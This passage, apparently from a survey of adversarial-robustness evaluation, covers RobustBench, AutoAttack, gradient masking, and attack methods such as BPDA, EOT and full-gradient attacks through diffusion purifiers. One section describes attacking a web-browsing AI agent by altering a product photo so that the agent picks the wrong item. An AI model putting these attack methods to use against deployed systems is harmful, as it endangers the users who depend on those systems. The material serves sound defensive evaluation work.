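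Designers who want their model listed must publish a paper and give the maintainers the trained weights, though the weights need not be public. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can list a model temporarily without its weights, but they mark that result "unverified" and may remove it later.

The leaderboard's maintainers also look for signs that AutoAttack has failed. Square uses less information about the model than the gradient attacks, so it should rarely succeed where they fail. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond their result, the program prints a warning and the leaderboard flags the entry. The rule came from k-Winners-Take-All, where Square lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points. When Croce and colleagues ran Square with 30 restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, compared with the 52.4% the defence's designers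 had reported. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy any test has found, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks to update it.

### The leading results

These were among RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 in spring 2026, ordered by their lowest accuracy in any test. The synthetic images are training images made by a generative model.

| Rank and entry | Network | Synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest found |
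|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial Robustness Limits | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2. MeanSparse, added to entry 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | as entry 1 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3. Adversarial Robustness Limits | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4. Robust Principles | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
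| 5. Better Diffusion Models | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 7. MeanSparse, added to entry 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | as entry 4 | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same list, so the best result has risen by almost 30 points since 2018. Adversarial training is still the basis of the leading entries. Much of the gain came from larger networks and more training data, as Wang (2024) also points out in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Entry 1 used 6,000 synthetic images for every real one in the CIFAR-10 training set. The effect of size is clearest when one paper compares networks trained on the same data. With 100 million synthetic images, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reached 58.50% with a small PreActResNet-18, 63.38% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with a WideResNet-70-16. The source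 of the images probably matters too, since entry 5 also used a WideResNet-70-16 and did better with half as many images, from a newer diffusion model.

Entry 1's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network on the list, but that network is a much smaller WideResNet-28-10. Bunzel criticises RobustBench for not including ordinary versions of its robust models, which would show the full loss of clean accuracy caused by the defence.

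The top three ImageNet models at 4/255 in Croce and colleagues' list are all versions of Swin-L, a large image transformer. The first was trained with MIMIR, a method that partly involves having the network fill in hidden parts of images, and has a robust accuracy of 59.68% and a clean accuracy of 78.62%. An adversarially trained Swin-L is second, with a robust accuracy of 59.56%, and the same model with MeanSparse is third, at 58.92%. The gap between the first two is six images out of 5,000, too few to establish which is better. The best ResNet-50 on the list, a much smaller network, reaches 34.96%.

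The leaderboard has been slow to add new work, and none of its CIFAR-10 or ImageNet entries at these limits dates from after 2024. As of August 2025, RobustBench's code had last changed in March, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The top entry is therefore the best result among defences submitted by about 2024, and newer defences may be stronger.

### Faulty attack programs and unequal budgets

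A tester who does not use RobustBench's own program has to choose another, and the choice can change the result, as the two APGD implementations that scored 90.9% and 26% showed. Those scores come from a benchmark that Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, built to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks. For each attack, they plot robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change. They also draw a curve for an ideal attacker who always uses the smallest successful change that any tested attack found. An attack's score on one model is

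(ρ · ε₀ − area under its curve) / (ρ · ε₀ − area under the ideal curve),

where ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the size at which the ideal attacker has broken every image. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and the ideal attacker needs changes of up to 10/255. In units of 1/255, the product ρ · ε₀ is 9. If the area under the ideal curve is 4.5 and the area under the attack's curve is 6, the attack scores 3/4.5, or 67%. The ideal attacker is only as good as the attacks in the benchmark, so a score of 100% does not mean that an attack finds every adversarial example.

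The benchmark gives every attack the same budget of forward and backward passes. An attack with one forward and one backward pass per iteration uses 200 passes in 100 iterations, but 1,000 if it runs five times from different starting points. When an attack exceeds the budget, the benchmark stops it and keeps the best image found so far. Many attack programs return the last image instead, even if an earlier one was better.

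Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the attacks they examined. In a 2025 summary of the results, they describe programs that crash or mishandle label numbers, and name only four attacks that consistently did best: σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD. PDPGD was faster than APGD, especially on large images.

A tester can catch many such faults by first attacking a public network with a known score. The RobustBench entry *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on the full CIFAR-10 test set. If an attack program reduces its accuracy only to 70%, the program or its settings are too weak to test a new defence. This check needs more than a handful of images. In RobustBench's tutorial, which uses 50 images, a simple PGD attack reduces that network's accuracy to 58% and two APGD attacks reduce it to 52%, a difference of three images.

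### An automated test suite

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) aims to automate more of the work by combining more than 50 attacks with quick checks that run first. One check, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, requires no attack. It compares the distance between categories in the network's last hidden layer with the spread within each category, on the theory that well-separated categories are harder to confuse. Talluri reports that the index takes 12 seconds of graphics-processor time per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack, and that it ranked ten RobustBench networks in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical).

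That result needs replicating, because Talluri gives the wrong AutoAttack score for three of the ten networks. For instance, Talluri lists one at 71.07%, but RobustBench lists the model with the same name at 63.35%.

A second check looks for gradient masking by measuring the average length of the loss gradient, and treats a length above 0.1 as a warning. Talluri chose this threshold to catch at least 92% of 12 known cases, so the reported detection rate of 92% is not an independent test. The check would also miss vanishing gradients, like those of the level-set defence, because their length is near zero. The suite has two further signals, a gap between white-box and black-box results and the gradient's sensitivity to noise, but it raises an alarm only if two of the three signals agree. The gradient check flagged two of the ten networks, the two with the lowest listed accuracies. RobustBench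 records no attack that beats AutoAttack on either, so the check may be detecting weak robustness rather than masking.

AUTO-ART also tests several norms and reports the worst result, which was on average 23.5 points below the ℓ∞ figure. That drop depends on the limits chosen, and Talluri's settings include ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit. For now, AUTO-ART is more useful for finding models that need closer testing than as a replacement for AutoAttack.

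### How far to trust an AutoAttack score

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Adding MultiTargeted, another attack that aims at many labels, never lowered the score by more than 0.13 points on 11 entries from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. These entries were all adversarially trained networks without unusual parts. For networks of this kind, AutoAttack is nearly as strong as the best known attacks.

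For one small network trained for verification, a proof confirms that the AutoAttack score is close to the true robust accuracy. The network has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 32.24%, so the true value lies between the two. Most entries have no certified lower bound.

Defences with unusual parts fare worse. MeanSparse adds a step that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. AutoAttack put entry 2 at 75.28%, apparently 1.6 points better than the network it was built on. APGD with BPDA, which replaces a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. The apparent improvement also disappeared for entry 7, which fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, and for a MeanSparse entry for CIFAR-100, which fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. A defence built on a neural differential equation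 fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when testers added images made by attacking the ordinary network underneath it.

RobustBench flags the differential-equation defence as potentially unreliable but not the two MeanSparse entries for CIFAR-10, so the lack of a flag is not enough to show that a defence is reliable. If a defence adds a component that ordinary adversarially trained networks lack, the tester needs an attack designed for that component, even when AutoAttack gives no warning.

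## Detecting false robustness and adapting the attack

MeanSparse appeared to make leading networks more robust until testers changed how the attack computed its gradients. This is typical of gradient masking, in which a defence hides or distorts the gradients an attack needs without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then stalls, and an honest tester reports a robust accuracy that is far too high.

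In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Shattered gradients come from a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or from unstable arithmetic that produces wrong values. Random gradients come from defences that draw new random numbers for each image, so the gradient of one run fits only that run. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that feed their output back into themselves many times. The gradient of such a loop is a product with one factor for each pass. Over 200 passes, factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻⁶⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and factors of 2 multiply to about 10⁶⁰, too large for it to store.

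### BPDA on a defence that rounds pixel values

Many defences put a preprocessing step g before the classifier f. If g rounds pixel values, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if g had been a smooth function that does nearly the same thing. When g(x) is close to x, the simplest stand-in is a function that leaves the image unchanged:

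gradient of L(f(g(x))) with respect to x ≈ gradient of L(f(u)) with respect to u, taken at u = g(x).

If g changes the image more than that, the attacker picks another smooth function h that resembles g and multiplies the right-hand side by the derivative of h at x.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17, which leaves four bits per value. The perturbation limit is 8 and the step size is 4. The table shows how three values change over two steps of PGD, assuming the gradients keep their signs.

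| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 60 | 102 |
| What the classifier receives | 102 | 68 | 102 |
| True gradient through the rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BPDA gradient | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Image after one step | 96 | 56 | 106 |
| What the classifier receives | 102 | 51 | 102 |
| Image after two steps | 92 | 52 | 110 |
| What the classifier receives | 85 | 51 | 102 |

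The third value, 102, is safe because it is a multiple of 17, so the nearest rounding boundary is 8.5 away. Only 16 of the 256 possible pixel values are this far from a boundary. For the second value, rounding helps the attacker, since a change of 4 in the image becomes a change of 17 in what the classifier receives.

The forward pass must use the real rounding. Otherwise, the first step would appear to make progress on all three values, although only the change to the second value had reached the classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes made the attack far weaker, and completely ineffective against one defence. They also warn that BPDA often needs extra steps because each gradient is slightly wrong.

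They used the unchanged-image version against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which is this kind of rounding. Both defences came from a paper that proposed five ways of transforming ImageNet photographs. The strongest of the five had kept more than 60% accuracy in its designers' tests. The attacks used BPDA, with averaging for the transformations that were also random, and cut the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% at the smallest limit its designers had considered.

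### EOT for random defences

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random runs of the defence. If t is a random transformation of the image, then

gradient of E[L(f(t(x)))] = E[gradient of L(f(t(x)))] ≈ (1/n) × the sum of the gradients of L(f(tᵢ(x))) for n random draws t₁, …, tₙ.

One defence enlarges each image to a random size and places it at a random position on a larger blank canvas, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small fixed set of these combinations, and called an attack on many more of them computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by drawing new combinations at each step instead of trying them all, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Another defence randomly switches off parts of the network.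 Its designers had tried only a single gradient step, and an attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced accuracy to 0%.

Averaging over a defence's random noise helps little if the attack optimises the wrong loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's scores change too much. The detector's designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255, and combining PGD with EOT had helped the attack only a little. PGD makes the classifier far more confident in the wrong label than it is about ordinary pictures, which the detector picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the difference between the image's scores and those of an ordinary picture from another category, averaged over the noise. The classifier then mislabelled every image,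 and the detector caught none.

### Long loops

When a defence cleans an image in a long loop, an attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating the loop. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function that produces only images the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z using the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier.

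This trick has limits against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest digit its generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the model's own outputs. A perfect search would return these digits unaltered, but the defence's actual search is imperfect and altered them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images. BPDA did better against PixelDefend, a purifier built on a different generative model. PixelDefend's designers had dismissed an attack through the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which BPDA reduced to 9%.

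### Warning signs

A tester often does not know in advance whether a defence masks gradients. The usual checks compare results that must follow a certain order if the attack is working properly.

One check is to run the attack with a very large perturbation limit. At ℓ∞ = 128/255, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. The classifier then gives all the images the same label, which is correct for 10% of them on CIFAR-10. A better attack should bring accuracy to 0%. If measured accuracy stays above 10% at this limit, the attack has missed adversarial examples that certainly exist.

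Another sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, because the white-box attack's extra information must then be making it worse. This is the basis of RobustBench's warning about Square. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. When its designers combined it with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against their white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial images built on another network. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce its accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they recorded for adversarial training alone. By the same reasoning, a one-step attack should not beat a many-step attack, and adding random noise should not produce adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Passing the black-box check is weaker evidence for a randomized defence because, as Carlini and colleagues note, attacks without gradients also do badly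 against randomness.

A third sign is accuracy that keeps falling as the attack takes more steps. Once an attack has converged, doubling the number of steps should not produce more adversarial examples. If it does, the measured accuracy depends partly on when the tester stopped. This sign can appear without any masking, since the attack may just be slow to converge.

The tester should also plot the loss, because each PGD step is supposed to raise it. k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that Square exposed on RobustBench, passes on only the largest values in each layer of the network. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on it for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40, the loss jumped up and down and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. A plot showed that this happened because the network's scores around an image formed flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, all within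 changes of 0.1% of the pixel range. Since a gradient describes only the stretch where it is computed, they averaged gradients from 20,000 random points around the image at every step. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%, well below what Square had reached.

If the loss rises steadily but the label does not change, the loss may be a poor measure of success, and more steps will not help.

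None of these checks is conclusive. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list. They add that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences, fails at least one. The noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had shown no clear warning signs.

### Reading the checks on screenshot purifiers

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, the November 2026 paper on purifiers for AI agents that read web pages, includes two of these checks. The agent sees a screenshot of a shop with five products and must choose the requested one. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product, by up to 64/255 in the main test, to make the agent pick it. The checks cover two diffusion purifiers. G@0.2 applies the same amount of noise everywhere, while DC-4 applies more noise to the areas the model attends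 to most.

The convergence check continued the attack from 60 steps to 180 and added a restart with APGD. On 20 pages, the accuracy of G@0.2 fell from 95% to 80%, while that of DC-4 fell only from 97.5% to 95%. In the main test on 60 pages, which stopped at 60 steps, G@0.2 kept 50.8% accuracy and DC-4 kept 57.5%. The figure for G@0.2 is therefore probably too high, and comparing the two purifiers after 60 steps favours G@0.2. An unfinished search is a more likely cause than masking, because the attack used exact gradients through every denoising step, and averaging eight noise draws per step instead of two left the accuracy of G@0.2 unchanged.

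The other check raised the perturbation limit on ten pages.

| Limit | DC-4 | G@0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

The 30% accuracy in the last row is consistent with chance. An agent that guesses among five products is right 20% of the time, and with only ten pages, a result of 30% has a 95% interval from about 11% to 60%. Accuracy clearly above chance would be a warning sign here, because the limit allows the attacker to turn the photo grey.

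The argument that accuracy must fall to chance does not carry over from CIFAR-10, because the attacker here may alter only one wrong product and the right one stays in full view. Turning the wrong product's photo grey would achieve little, since the undefended agent still chose correctly on 93.5% of pages when the researchers blanked out a wrong product's photo. Accuracy could also fall below the chance level of 20%, reaching 0% if an attack always made the agent choose the wrong product. The large drop in accuracy between 24/255 and 128/255 shows that a larger perturbation limit helps the attack, but ten pages are too few to tell whether masking is present.

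### Three rounds of re-evaluation

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Three re-evaluations account for many of these breaks.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients: thermometer encoding, the image transformations, random resizing, random switching-off, PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and a detector based on an image's distance from its neighbours. Their attacks broke Defense-GAN partly and the other six completely. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute the claims made for them. Mądry and colleagues, who designed one of the two, had already run all the checks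 for masking on it.

After that, defenders began to design attacks against their own work. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests, and circumvented all thirteen with existing techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking whether it suited theirs. All but one of the design teams accepted that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

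The successful attacks were simpler than the ones that had failed. One defence combined three networks, four scoring terms and heavy randomness. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term differed much between labels, and PGD aimed at that term alone brought accuracy below 5%. Another defence compressed images before classifying them, and its designers had tested it only with adversarial images made for the unprotected classifier. The compression was differentiable, so an ordinary attack on the whole system worked. It needed to change about 15 pixels, the same number as an attack on an undefended network.

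The third round concerned defences that adapt at test time by running an optimization for every image, the kind RobustBench excludes. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of them on CIFAR-10, eight at 8/255 and the activation-correcting defence at 2/255. "Model alone" is the same classifier's accuracy under attack without the added defence.

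| What the defence does for each image | Computing time | Reported | Retested | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation designed to be stable | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the network's internal activations | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raises the loss for all labels at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
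| Makes answers agree on two altered copies | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one cleaning step learned in training | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Lowers a detector's suspicion | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores structure found in natural images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Cleans ten noisy copies with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the defences scored below the robust classifier they were supposed to improve, though some by only one or two points on 1,000 images. The generative purifier in the last row added protection against the attacks tried, but less than ordinary adversarial training provides.

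The errors behind the reported figures varied. The generative purifier's original evaluation used BPDA even though every step of the defence was differentiable. Croce and colleagues used the true gradient, averaged over 200 runs, and halved the reported accuracy. BPDA should therefore be used only when gradients are missing or useless. It also gets weaker as a defence takes more steps, because it treats the whole loop as if it left the image unchanged. Against the defence that compares two altered copies, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the last. Against the defence that raises the loss for all labels, they computed the attack on a version with five optimization steps and tested the resulting images on the full version with twenty.

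Several designers tested their defences with transfer attacks, running AutoAttack on the classifier alone and passing the resulting images to the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example, so many of the test images were unaltered and the results overstated robustness. This procedure gave the differential-equation defence an accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues used APGD and also kept the altered images from failed attempts, accuracy was 52.2%.

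The confidence-raising defence could not have worked, because raising a classifier's confidence in its predicted label does not change the label, so the same adversarial examples still fool it. Raising confidence does flatten the loss, which stops attacks that rely on gradients or confidence scores. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced the accuracy of the defended and undefended classifiers to the same 66.6%. Running a label-only attack on both versions is an easy first test of any such addition.

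### One defence from diagnosis to attack

One of the thirteen defences of 2020 shows how a tester gets from a suspicious result to a working attack. It borrows from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so the receiver can correct errors. The defence trains several networks, each to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. Each question divides the labels into two groups, so every label has its own row of expected answers. The defence returns the label whose row is closest to the networks' answers. Its designers hoped that an image altered to fool one network would not fool the others. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

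Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the designers' own graph showed nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. That limit is enough to turn every image grey, so true accuracy could not be above roughly 10%. The designers had read the same graph as evidence against masking because accuracy fell quickly as the limit grew.

The cause was in the code, which passed each network's score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then took a logarithm. It then converted the results into probabilities as usual, and the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. This chain is numerically unstable. For a score of 20, the sigmoid is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed slope is zero.

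For the attack, Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss that compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the wrong labels. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, ran each attack five times, and kept any adversarial example found along the way. These routine measures reduced accuracy to below 5%.

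Reading the code was the decisive step, and it is hard to build into a fixed test. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Talluri, who built AUTO-ART to automate as much testing as possible, likewise found no single procedure that covers deterministic and random classifiers, models that combine images with text, and agents.

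### Compression-based purifiers that resist attack

*Keep It Real* (Räber et al., 2025) describes a group of purifiers that resisted attack better. A compression-based purifier encodes the image in fewer bits and then rebuilds it, which may discard the attacker's changes along with other fine detail. JPEG does this with fixed rules, and newer compressors use neural networks. Some of these aim for realism, which means making the rebuilt picture look like a natural photograph. If a realistic compressor loses the texture of a tree's leaves, it generates a plausible new one.

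Two of the tested compressors, CRDR and MRIC, have a realism setting, so the researchers could vary realism within a single model. They put each compressor in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and attacked the whole system on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, their strongest attack left 34.5% accuracy with CRDR at high realism and 16.3% at low realism. With MRIC, the figures were 39.0% and 26.7%. With JPEG, accuracy was 5.2%.

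Most of these attacks used ten steps, and a longer run on 5,000 images shows that ten were too few. With no attack, CRDR's accuracy was 62.0% at high realism and 46.1% at low realism.

| PGD steps at 4/255 | High realism | Low realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.2% |
| 200 | 19.9% | 7.7% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 7.7% |

The headline figure therefore overstates CRDR's robustness by a wide margin. But the curve has nearly levelled off by 400 steps, and realism still gives an advantage. Higher clean accuracy does not fully explain this advantage, since 19.2% is almost a third of 62.0%, while 7.7% is a sixth of 46.1%.

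Masking does not seem to explain the difference. It did occur in Hyperprior, another compressor in the study. White-box PGD left Hyperprior's accuracy at 78.8%, and replacing its gradients with random numbers barely changed the result, so the gradients carried no usable information. When the researchers trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used it as the stand-in for BPDA, accuracy fell to 1.0%. For CRDR at high realism, the true gradients gave a much stronger attack than BPDA did. At 4/255, they reduced accuracy to 35.9%, compared with 47.6% for BPDA with an imitating network and 56.4% for BPDA with the unchanged image. At 16/255, 400 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 1.3%. The loss was also no more jagged at high realism than at low realism, though in both cases it was several times more jagged than the undefended classifier's loss.

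At 16/255, BPDA with the imitating network left 8.0% accuracy and white-box PGD left 13.9%, probably because BPDA ran for 100 steps and white-box PGD for ten. In the longer runs, white-box PGD left only 2.5% after 100 steps. Räber and colleagues instead take the difference at 16/255 as a sign that true gradients become less useful for large changes, which would suggest masking.

The evidence supports a real but modest effect. The 19.2% is still an upper bound, and the classification attacks all used cross-entropy, which can miss adversarial examples that other losses find. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench keeps 35% accuracy at the same limit under AutoAttack, well above 19.2%. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven models from that leaderboard, it lowered the accuracy of every one, with and without an attack.

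They left out compressors built on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic images, because attacking them takes too much computation. They did try BPDA with an imitating network on 100 images protected by a diffusion purifier. Accuracy was 68% without an attack and 69% under attack at 8/255, so the imitating network had given the attack no useful direction. The researchers suspect that the purifier's output varies too much between runs for another network to imitate, so computing exact gradients through the denoising steps looks more promising.

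## Attacking through a diffusion purifier

DiffPure, the purifier that Nie and colleagues introduced, cleans an image in two stages and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The first stage adds noise in a single calculation:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x + √(1 − α(t\*)) · z.

Here x is the submitted image, z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and t\* is a time between 0 and 1 that the defender chooses. The factor α falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1, so a later t\* keeps less of the image and adds more noise.

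The second stage removes the noise in many small steps of length h:

x̂(t − h) = x̂(t) + ½β(t)h · [x̂(t) + 2s(x̂(t), t)] + √(β(t)h) · z′.

β(t) is the rate at which the first stage adds noise at time t, and z′ is fresh noise. The function s is a neural network that estimates in which direction a noisy image becomes more probable. It learned this from natural images with noise added. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses t\* = 0.1 and h = 0.001, so the network runs 100 times per image. Two runs on the same image give slightly different results.

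### How much noise to add

With the usual noise schedule, α(0.1) is about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, on the scale from −1 to 1 that these models use for pixel values. A perturbation limit of 8/255 allows a change of about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise at any one pixel is about five times as large as the attack. But the attacker coordinates the changes across pixels, whereas the noise is independent at each one. Over all 3,072 values, an attack at the full limit moves the image by about ten standard deviations of the noise, so someone who knew both the clean and the altered image could tell their noisy versions apart almost without error. The noise therefore does not erase the attack, and the defence depends on how the denoising network responds to what is left.

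Nie and colleagues support the design with two theorems. One proves that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images, but it does not say how close they are at t\* = 0.1. The other limits how far the purified image can be from the clean original:

distance ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S.

δ is the attacker's change, γ is half the total of β up to t\*, C depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and S depends on the largest output of the network s. The last two terms grow with t\*, which reflects the risk that too much noise destroys the content. For CIFAR-10 at t\* = 0.1, the middle term alone is above 26, while ‖δ‖ is at most 3.5. The bound is far too loose to guarantee the right label.

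In practice, researchers choose t\* by experiment. As t\* grew, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Nie and colleagues settled on 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks and 0.075 for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and 0.15 for ImageNet. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, clean accuracy was 91.0% at t\* = 0.075 and 89.0% at t\* = 0.1.

Defenders also argue that the output must be a natural image. If the network s were exact and the process started from noisy natural images, the denoising steps would pass back through the same distributions as the noising process and end at natural images. Kassis and colleagues quote an earlier result that makes this precise: the probability of an output u is proportional to

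p(u) · exp(−α‖u − x‖² / (2(1 − α))),

where p is the density of natural images and α is taken at t\*. A likely output is thus a natural picture close to the submitted one. The argument has two gaps. The network only approximates the right direction, and it learned to do so on noisy natural images, not on images designed to mislead it. And even a natural-looking output can show the wrong category, or be one that the classifier gets wrong.

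### Three ways to compute the gradient

Memory is the main obstacle, because ordinary gradient computation stores every intermediate result of every network run. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation running from the purified image back to the noisy one. It rebuilds the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant. In theory the gradient is exact, but with steps of finite length the rebuilt images differ increasingly from the real ones, and the gradient becomes less accurate. Lee and Kim measured the effect on the defence built on a stable differential equation, which is small enough for ordinary gradients. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with the adjoint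 method and 49.28% with ordinary gradients.

Lee and Kim proposed attacking larger purifiers through a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, for example 10 instead of 100. The attacker computes ordinary gradients through this shorter process. These gradients are exact for the surrogate, which differs slightly from the real purifier. The attacker then runs the finished image through the full defence.

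Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the real purifier. The program runs all 100 steps and saves only the image that enters each one, about 1.2 megabytes in total for a CIFAR-10 picture. It then works backwards. For each step, it loads the saved image, reruns that step alone, and applies the chain rule:

gradient at x̂(t) = (derivative of x̂(t − h) with respect to x̂(t))ᵀ · gradient at x̂(t − h).

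Checkpointing discards each step's intermediate results before moving back to the previous step. A final multiplication by √α(t\*) accounts for the noising stage. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that checkpointing kept memory use constant and roughly doubled computing time. Without checkpointing, the gradient computation ran out of memory after 150 steps on the purifier they used for this comparison.

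Each of these gradients comes from one random run, so the attacker still has to average over many. Kassis and colleagues repeatedly computed averaged gradients for one image and found that the variation between them fell as each average covered more runs, up to about 64. Earlier tests typically used 10 to 20. Averaging takes a lot of computation. On an A100 graphics processor, one attack step takes about 17 seconds with ten runs and 53 seconds with 128. At ten runs, 100 steps on 256 images take about five days, unless the program stops early on images where the attack has already succeeded.

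An attack sometimes works better with an approximate gradient than with the exact one. Lee and Kim tested purifiers that repeat the cycle of noising and denoising. The best attacks on a three-cycle purifier computed gradients through only two cycles, and the best attacks on a five-cycle purifier computed them through three. A longer chain contains more randomness, which may make its gradients harder to use. A tester with enough computing time should run both kinds of attack and count an image as broken if either one reliably succeeds.

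### DiffPure's score on CIFAR-10

The table covers one configuration of DiffPure: CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, a perturbation limit of 8/255, and a single purification of each finished adversarial image. Kassis and colleagues report the 62.11% figure from a 2025 paper by Liu and others.

| Test | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
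| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD | 46.84% |
| Liu and others | Checkpointing | AutoAttack | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointing, corrected | AutoAttack | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Checkpointing | APGD | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Checkpointing | PGD | 43.53% |

The largest drop came in 2023, when Lee and Kim kept PGD but replaced the adjoint method with the surrogate, and accuracy fell by 27.5 points. BPDA would not have revealed the weakness, since it left accuracy at 81.45%. The four lowest results, from three research groups using two kinds of gradient, lie between 43.5% and 48.1%. They agree within their margins of error, which are four to six points for samples of 256 to 512 images.

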